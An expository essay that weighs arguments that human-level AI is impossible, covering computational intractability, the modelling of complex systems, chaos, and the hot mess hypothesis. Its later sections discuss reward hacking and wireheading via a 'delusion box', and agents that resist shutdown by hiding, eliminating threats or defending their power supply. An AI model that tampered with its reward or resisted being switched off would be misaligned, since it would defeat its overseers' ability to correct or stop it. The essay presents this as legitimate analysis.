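Many problems that a computer could solve in principle would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if the time needed to solve it grows too fast with its size for any realistic computer. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present a proof that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They accept that the mind may be a form of computation, and that a human-like program could therefore exist, but they argue that no engineer could find it in a realistic amount of time. Their proof is meant to cover every learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

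### P, NP and NP-hard problems

The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One NP problem is *satisfiability*, which asks whether some set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. For example, a party host may want a guest list that meets hundreds of conditions like "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". A computer can check any one guest list quickly, but 100 possible guests allow 2¹⁰⁰ lists, or about 10³⁰.

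A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that satisfiability is NP-hard, and researchers soon found many more examples. As Dean and Naibo recount, these results helped establish NP-hardness as sufficient reason to regard a problem as intractable. Arguments from NP-hardness assume that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

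### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free, unbiased examples of situations paired with what a person might do in them, and can freely use any learning method.

In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* bits and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. A behaviour chosen at random is therefore human-like with probability |*Bₛ*|/|*B*|, where the bars mean the number of items in a set. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution *D* and has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

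Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Suppose *n* is 10,000, both are 1/*n*, and half of all behaviours are human-like. Then the program's behaviour has to be human-like only 50.01 per cent of the time, and the method may fail in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if even this is intractable, building real human-level AI must be too.

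### The reduction

They call their result the Ingenia theorem. Its proof is a *reduction*, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of *n*-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size is right with a probability above

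1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*))

where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is 1/2, the second term is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The problem is to tell which of the two is true.

That may look easy, but van Rooij and colleagues derive its hardness from a theorem in Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which settled a long-standing question about learning efficient programs. The reduction then goes as follows:

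1. Suppose that a method *M* performs Ingenia's task in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours. Set the limit *K* to *k*.
3. Run *M* many times on the samples. With the figures above, if a perfect program exists, 100,000 runs give *M* a chance of more than 99.99 per cent of succeeding at least once.
4. Test each program that *M* produces on fresh samples and keep the best. Ten billion samples are enough to tell 50.01 per cent from 50 per cent reliably.
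5. If the best program beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

These numbers are large, but they grow only as powers of *n*, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time. *M* would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If no fast method, even one that uses random numbers, can do that, *M* cannot exist.

### Decoys

Existing AI systems often seem human-like, which appears to contradict the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that developers made these systems either with a fast method or by stopping a slow one early, so the systems can't have solved the problem. They call such systems *decoys*. They think people overrate them because the tests are too lenient and because researchers treat a record score as if it meant good accuracy. They cite studies in which stricter tests exposed errors that people don't make. They also don't think that engineers could model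 language, reasoning and perception separately and then join the parts. If both steps were tractable, the whole process would be too, which the theorem rules out.

The errors in those studies are real, but van Rooij and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations". An AI could be wrong in that many situations and still be right nearly all the time. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations that can be described in 1,000 bits, so a program that handled 99.9 per cent of them correctly would still fail in about 10²⁹⁸. They also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they can attribute any good result to a weak test.

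The proof's low standard for success causes a worse problem. Suppose the situations are typed questions and the behaviours are strings of 100 letters and spaces, with shorter replies padded with spaces. By Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, only about one such string in 10¹¹³ reads like English. A program that always answers "I don't know" requires no learning, yet a person might well give that answer to one question in twenty. The program would beat chance by almost five percentage points, far more than the theorem is supposed to allow. So the distribution of human replies to typed questions, at least, is not one of those that make Ingenia's task hard.

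### Human behaviour is one distribution

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified the underlying mistake, which is that *D* has two meanings (Guerzhoy, 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*; published as a reply in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026). When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 of the proof it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on samples from that other distribution, in which case it would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

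The proof does work if *M* must learn from every distribution that a fast process can generate. But then it shows only that some efficient programs are impossible to learn efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "human-like behaviour" with "correct label", every step of the proof stays the same, because no step relies on facts about people. The proof would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would also show that learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is intractable, although a program only has to average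 the brightness of the pixels.

He also compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability in general is NP-hard. How hard a particular problem is depends on its structure. If each of the host's conditions has only two parts, such as "Ann comes or Ben comes", the problem is easy. If the host leaves Ann out, Ben has to come, which may settle whether Carla comes, and so on. If this chain leads to a contradiction, the host starts again with Ann on the list. When conditions have three parts, leaving Ann out still leaves a choice between the other two, and the combinations multiply.

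Van Rooij and colleagues' result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, although they regard it as one because they gave Ingenia so many advantages. They also made the task harder in one respect, by requiring a method that copes with any distribution, whereas human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and English speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences.

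### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. He thinks a valid proof of intractability would first need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and would also have to account for inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner is best on every problem, but a particular learner may suit human behaviour very well.

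Another way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that no method can learn. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce output that is very hard to predict. For example, a spy might encode a message by adding a secret random number to each letter. Without those numbers, no machine could learn to predict the coded message, and neither could a person who knew the spy well. Guerzhoy says that a repaired proof would need the unlearnable behaviour to be interesting in itself. He adds that learning might become easy if the training data included people's intermediate steps, or computer code for the same algorithm.

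Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published an answer. The closest thing to one is the point, which Guerzhoy attributes to their paper and to a social media post by van Rooij, that the proof considers only distributions that a fast process can generate. This restriction excludes some strange cases but leaves many that have nothing to do with people. For example, a good cipher runs quickly, but its output is unpredictable to anyone without the key.

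In 2026 two of the original researchers, van Rooij and Guest, restated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. They treat the theorem as settled, and the main text of their article doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They worry mainly that psychologists will mistake AI systems for theories of the mind. In a statement from Radboud University, where both work, Guest compares such systems to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them.

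That is a reasonable warning to psychologists, but a sailor who needs to leave harbour at high water can still rely on the tide table. Likewise, an AI can be useful or dangerous without explaining human thought or resembling it. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. Even a valid proof that machines can't learn to imitate people would not rule out machines that outperform people.

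### What evolution shows

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they rely on. A sceptic may hold that human-level language is:

- impossible for any computer to produce, as Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem implies;
- computable but intractable;
- tractable, but impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data;
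- too complex for a language model to represent;
- not a computational process at all.

Guerzhoy puts the Ingenia theorem in the third group. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument belongs to the second. Fodor thought that intelligence requires solving the "frame problem", working out what an event changes and what it leaves unchanged. The general problem is intractable, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. The fourth group includes comparisons between language models and much simpler programs that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding ones. Such a program can't add two numbers of any length, because it can't use digits that came before those words. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments that seem to belong in other groups are really about learning, since large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions. None of the arguments comes close to a proof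 about human-level language.

Guerzhoy also argues from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Such an event could happen somewhere in a large enough universe, and only there would anyone exist to wonder about it. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ.

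Another possibility is that producing language users was an easy case of a problem that is intractable in general, in which case P and NP could still be different. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger, whereas evolution produced one species on one planet. A host who finds a suitable guest list hasn't shown that satisfiability is easy in general, since that particular list of conditions may have been an easy one. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a forum post, makes a similar point about protein folding, arguing that evolution "found a tractable island inside an intractable ocean" by keeping the proteins that fold reliably.

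Evolution's success also doesn't show that engineers have enough computing power to do the same. Very roughly, 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth. Even if simulating each one took a single operation, which is far too low, the total would be 100 billion times the 10²⁹ operations that Davidson and colleagues expected a future AI model to need for its training. But, as Bremermann pointed out, life has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of genes, so evolution did not depend on exhaustive search.

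Engineers also have a vast record of what language users say and do, which evolution lacked. According to the forum post, an easy region may still be out of reach without a great deal of prior work. For proteins, biologists did that work by measuring many thousands of structures in the laboratory, and DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from them. For language, people did it by writing. Evolution therefore gives good reason to think that the task is finite and has a structure that a search can exploit, but it doesn't indicate how much work the task will take engineers.

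### What NP-hardness does rule out

Complexity theory limits AI, and AI recently strengthened one of those limits. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about satisfying many constraints at once. Every point in a network gets one of several colours, and a rule on each link pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the colour of one point determines the colours of its neighbours, which determine the colours of their neighbours. The problem becomes hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. According to the conjecture, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one where no colouring obeys even 1 per cent. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question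 in the study of how hard problems are to solve.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included a proof of the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that it comes with a version in Lean. He quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The result implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. According to Moshkovitz, OpenAI also proved this for the main applications without relying on the conjecture.

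One application is Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible are cut, meaning that they run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always cuts at least about 87.8 per cent as many links as the best division does. In large networks where the best division cuts 84.5 per cent of the links, their method cuts at least about 74.2 per cent. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method, even one run by a superintelligence, can guarantee 75 per cent for every such network.

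But NP-hardness doesn't indicate how quickly the number of steps grows. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that any attempt to scale up to human-level complexity would necessarily take an astronomical amount of resources. Many researchers had assumed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which implies that satisfiability with three-part conditions takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of choices, *n*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that OpenAI's models proved this hypothesis false. The number of steps may still grow faster than any polynomial. If it were 2^(√*n*), for example, 10,000 choices would take about 10³⁰ steps, which is infeasible, but 900 choices would take only about a billion. If it were 2ⁿ, 900 choices would take about 10²⁷¹ steps.

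AI is also finding faster methods where no theorem forbids them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from the October release, includes a polynomial-time method for scheduling jobs on three identical machines and a faster method for Subset Sum, the NP-hard problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a target. The new Subset Sum method takes about 2^(0.49*n) steps for *n* numbers, compared with about 2^(0.5*n) for the classic method from the 1970s. For 100 numbers, that saves only about half the steps.

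The hardness of Max Cut is also a worst-case result, and practical problems are often much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard too, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. An AI could likewise plan deliveries far better than human planners do without having a fast method for every possible map.

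## The argument that minds and their surroundings cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like program may exist and deny only that engineers could find it in a realistic time. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that nobody can ever build one. They compare this impossibility to that of a perpetual motion machine, and they think engineers cannot match even the general intelligence of a crow. A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length technical argument against an AI catastrophe and chose theirs.

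Slightly simplified, the argument is:

1. The only way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain is a complex system, so AGI is impossible.

Unlike Penrose, who looks for new physics in the brain, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the known laws of physics govern it. But they argue that nobody can use those laws to calculate what the brain will do. They list seven properties of complex systems, including parts and interactions that change over time, a constant supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and tiny differences that grow into large ones. By contrast, they call a working nuclear reactor a "logic system", because engineers can predict its behaviour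 with equations. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) expect a machine to emulate the mind only partially at best, as a weather forecast emulates the weather.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) applied an earlier version of the argument to conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, so no program can emulate dialogue, and an AI that can't do that is not an AGI. In a reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) added that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so nobody could collect enough training material. The count is right, since 1,000 possible remarks at each turn would allow a trillion conversations in four turns. But AlphaGo learned to play Go without seeing more than a tiny fraction of the legal positions.

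### A gamble that pays on average and ruins most players

The most formal version of the case is in Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, and it depends on the idea of ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories at a single moment. In symbols,

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*)/*n* → *E*[*X*]

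as *n* grows, where the *x*'s are successive values in one history and *E*[*X*] is the average over all the possible ones. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will a thousand people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble described by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the wealth of someone who wins as often as they lose shrinks at a rate of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

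After two rounds, £100 has become £225, £90, £90 or £36, with each of the four outcomes equally likely. The average is £110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150 and the typical player has 52 pence, because a few huge winners hold nearly all the money. A player who used the group's average to forecast their own winnings would be badly wrong.

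### When new cases differ from the training data

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training adjusts a program *f* to make its average error on *n* examples as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* is the correct answer for example *xᵢ*, and the loss measures how far the program's answer is from *yᵢ*. Developers use this average to estimate the error the program will make in use. Learning theory supports the estimate only if the training examples and the cases the program meets in use come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so those cases will always include something the examples didn't cover. If they are right, a low error in training doesn't guarantee a low error in use.

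Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model. The gamble in their own example is non-ergodic, yet a one-line model describes it completely, and anyone can use that model to work out the 52 pence. They say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be so, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

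The gamble also shows that a program can succeed on data unlike its training data. Suppose it learned the rule by watching players who had around £100. It would predict the next round just as well for a player with £13,000, because the rule would be the same. Real systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody can prove in advance which rules will continue to hold. But a system can succeed without such a proof. Most doctors who move to another continent still do their jobs well, although they see different diseases in different proportions and no theorem guarantees that their diagnoses will be good.

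### Simulating a brain

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Since the brain is a finite physical system, the principle implies that a computer could do whatever a brain does.

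Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would in any case need the brain's equations and its exact starting state. This would require data on about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy, which is more than anyone could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one history in an unpredictable world and could not forecast that world.

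The difficulty of measurement probably rules out copying a particular person's brain particle by particle. But it limits what people can find out, not what computers can do, and Landgrebe and Smith say they don't claim that the brain's dynamics are uncomputable once known. Their point about forecasting is weaker, because a simulated brain with a camera and a voice could respond to events as well as the original, which can't forecast the world either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as responding adequately to new situations, so the simulation would be intelligent by their definition.

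They also respond to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They correctly say that it doesn't show that training will find the right network. The theorem removes one possible obstacle to AGI but doesn't rule out others.

### A proof or a record of failures?

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith say they mean *mathematical* impossibility, like the impossibility of writing a program that solves the halting problem. They explain that this kind of impossibility doesn't come from any shortcoming in data, hardware, software or human brains. But in their 2024 reply, they trace the limit to the "(almost certainly biological) foundations of our mathematical skills". That is a shortcoming of human brains, and it might not apply to an AI that does mathematics.

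In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at Buffalo, points out that Turing proved his theorem about the halting problem, whereas Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable proof. He thinks they show at most that no *known* mathematics can fully model complex systems. They appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to conclude that no mathematics ever will, saying that both thought such an advance impossible. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that modelling such systems would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

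The claim therefore has about the same standing as the Paris Academy's 1775 vote against perpetual motion. Both rest on a long record of failure by experts and a plausible explanation for it. But the law of energy conservation, which rules out perpetual motion, was established only later, and Landgrebe and Smith have no equivalent law.

Even a proven mathematical impossibility may not hinder engineers. One of the book's examples is that no general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies that attract each other by gravity. The philosopher Jonathan Simon notes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) that NASA nevertheless used good approximations to hit an asteroid 160 metres across from seven million miles away and change its path.

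### Building a mind without a model of one

Simon (2023), in a review of the book for the journal *Dialectica*, questions whether AGI requires a predictive model of the brain. Nobody can predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but meteorologists can simulate a storm that behaves like a typical hurricane. In the same way, engineers might build a system with human-level intelligence that doesn't match any actual person. In the longer paper he compares such a system to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine. It couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but people made music with it.

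Rapaport likewise argues that AI researchers want to reproduce what the brain achieves, which may not require copying how it works. Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never demanded a perfect copy. They say that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if a mathematical model predicts how the *device* will behave.

This requirement differs from the one in the book, which was a model of the brain, and it is too strict. In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith remark that no mathematical model exists for how friction slows car and aeroplane tyres. Manufacturers make and test tyres without one. Landgrebe and Smith also agree that people can create intelligence without mathematics, since they can have children.

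### How people cope with an unpredictable world

The other half of the case is that an AGI would have to deal with weather, markets and other people, which nobody can model accurately. But humans also have to deal with these things without accurate models. Simon points out that nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a given street at three in the afternoon a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model would, then people don't cope, and if it only means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer may be able to do that too.

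Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but they deny having made it. They blame the assumption that the brain is some sort of computer. In their 2026 paper they write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, although nobody can model those processes mathematically. They don't explain why a brain can do this and a computer can't. If brains can do this without an accurate model of the world, the lack of one can't be what stops machines.

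They also argue that a machine can never have a will, and so can't seek power. But goal-directed AI only has to choose actions by their expected results. A chess program does this well enough to beat any human, whether or not it has a will. Rapaport adds that an AI might fail to understand a pun and still "rule the world".

### What flawed tests show

Supporters of AGI often point to rising scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test problems. Much of the 2026 paper is about why these scores deserve less trust. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether AI can fix real software faults. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from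 memory, presumably because the solutions were in their training data.

A model that remembers the answers scores too high, but some of the flawed tests made scores too low by rejecting correct solutions. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a newer benchmark when it was released, while similar models scored more than 70 per cent on the old one. The newer benchmark uses software that isn't public, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, which explains part of the difference.

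They conclude that bad tests weaken the evidence that machines have general intelligence, but don't show that machines can't have it. They predict that tests with truly new material will show that machines can't handle anything absent from their training data. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 is strong evidence against that prediction, because Claude had no earlier proof to memorise.

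### How far ahead anyone can see

Chaos theory, which studies systems in which small differences grow exponentially, does set an exact limit on prediction. Suppose that an error in measuring such a system doubles in every period τ. An initial error δ grows to δ × 2^(*t*/τ) after time *t*. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for

*t* = τ log₂(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, better instruments help surprisingly little. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only log₂ 1000, or about ten, doubling times.

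Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to about 2.4 centimetres. That is as wide as a disk, so nobody can tell which way the ball will go next. A person who judges the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, and judging it a thousand times more precisely adds just over four more. To predict 24 bounces, a machine would have to locate the ball to within a distance thousands of times smaller than a proton.

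Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, since the error comes from the measurement and even a perfect calculation would magnify it. But the limit restricts people at least as much as machines. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. If an agent had to predict chaotic systems to achieve its goals, people could not achieve theirs.

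### Steering without a long forecast

An agent doesn't need to predict far ahead if it can keep correcting its course. Suppose someone balances a broom upright on one hand, and any lean doubles every fifth of a second. Without correction, a lean of a tenth of a degree grows to more than 25 degrees in 1.6 seconds, and the broom falls. But if the person looks every fifth of a second and brings the lean back to a tenth of a degree, it never exceeds two tenths. They can keep the broom up for minutes while forecasting only a fifth of a second ahead. In the terms of Touchette and Lloyd's work on control, they need about one new bit of observation for each doubling.

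An agent can often avoid the chaos altogether. Skilled pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, so it rarely reaches the disks. Heninger treats this as a sign of how chaos limits players. A reader replying to the version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong says that control usually consists of avoiding such situations.

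Corrections work only if they are fast and strong enough. No one can push a hurricane off course, however often they measure it, but a city can build a sea wall that helps whichever way the storm turns. Chaos also rules out plans that depend on a long series of unpredictable events with no chance to intervene. An AI could not rely on one small change today to decide an election ten years from now. It would have to keep watching events and adjusting its plans until polling day, as human campaigners do.

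## Whether greater capability undermines the pursuit of goals

An agent that keeps correcting its course has to keep the same goal. If machines abandoned or lost track of their goals as they became more capable, a law could rule out highly capable, goal-directed AI while still allowing highly capable AI. Some researchers have suggested this would happen, either because a clever machine would find it easier to fake success than to achieve it, or because intelligence makes behaviour less consistent.

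### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed the "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, in a joking tweet. According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, Bach was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI so fixated on making paperclips that it endangered humanity. Bach answered that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than "hacking its reward function", the rule that scores its behaviour. *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that presents the argument sympathetically, says that an AI capable of killing everyone for the sake of paperclips could more easily bribe someone to change its code, or aim gamma rays at its own memory to maximise its score. Researchers call such tampering *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate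 their own brains.

Ring and Orseau formalized the idea mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined agents with unlimited computing power that always choose the action with the highest expected utility, and gave them a *delusion box*, which is any device that lets an agent alter its own inputs.

One of the agents receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose it thinks a delusion box exists with probability *P*, and that if one does, honest work would earn an average reward of *r*. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least *P*, because a working box can always show a reward of 1. Honest work has an expected reward of at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if it pays the maximum whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

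*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

If honest work earns half the maximum reward, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Another kind of agent has a goal defined by what it observes. A tidying robot of this kind would meet its goal if its camera showed a tidy room, even if the camera was pointed at a photograph. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent can use a box that changes what it observes, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box could display success in three steps and the real job took ten, the agent would use the box once it thought the probability that the box would work was above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. An agent that seeks correct predictions also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. But an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because invented data would teach it nothing about the world.

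So the Lebowski theorem fails for one of the four agents even in its own formal setting. Ring and Orseau also present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs.

### Goals about the world

The three agents that cheat all have goals that depend only on their inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining the goal on the agent's model of the world instead. Suppose an agent can either make 1,000 paperclips or rewire its paperclip counter to read a billion. It will rewire the counter if its goal is a high reading, but if its goal is to make paperclips, it will predict that rewiring the counter makes none, and so it will make the 1,000. It judges both options by its current goal, not by how successful it would later believe it was. For the same reason, a mother who wants her children to be safe would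 refuse a pill that made her falsely believe they were.

This solution requires the agent to have an accurate model of the world. But an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways, for example by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

Giving an AI a goal of this kind may be difficult in practice, especially if its developers train it with a reward signal. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), surveyed the proposed remedies for wireheading and concluded that the problem was still unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity. If so, developers don't know how to prevent wireheading reliably, but this doesn't prove that it must happen.

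A wireheading machine would not necessarily be idle, either. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change or delete. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent's best strategy was the same as that of an agent whose only purpose is to survive, because the box gives the maximum reward as long as the agent's code remains intact. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

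If people have a 1 per cent chance of switching a machine off each year, it will run for about 100 years on average. Reducing the chance to 0.1 per cent would extend that to about 1,000 years and multiply the total reward by ten. Achieving that reduction could take a great deal of planning and skill. A machine that defended its power supply for centuries would be pursuing a goal, though not the one its designers intended.

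### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher now at Anthropic, questioned whether intelligent machines would pursue goals consistently. He observed that people are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they constantly undermine themselves and change their minds. His "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

He tested this by asking scientists he knew for their opinions. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

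The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the results suggestive. A crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of its behaviour. He also points out that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the agent becomes five times as effective.

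Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested AI models directly. The group, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, while a hot mess would have high variance. The group's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error.

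For example, suppose an AI repairs a program and its code passes a test in 24 of 30 runs, or 80 per cent. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 0.2. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80 per cent.

The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about topics such as being switched off. In general, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the group also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

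The effect of model size was less clear. Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, but this trend was noisy. The group also trained small networks, with 47,000 to five million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended closer to that point, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

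### What the incoherence measure leaves out

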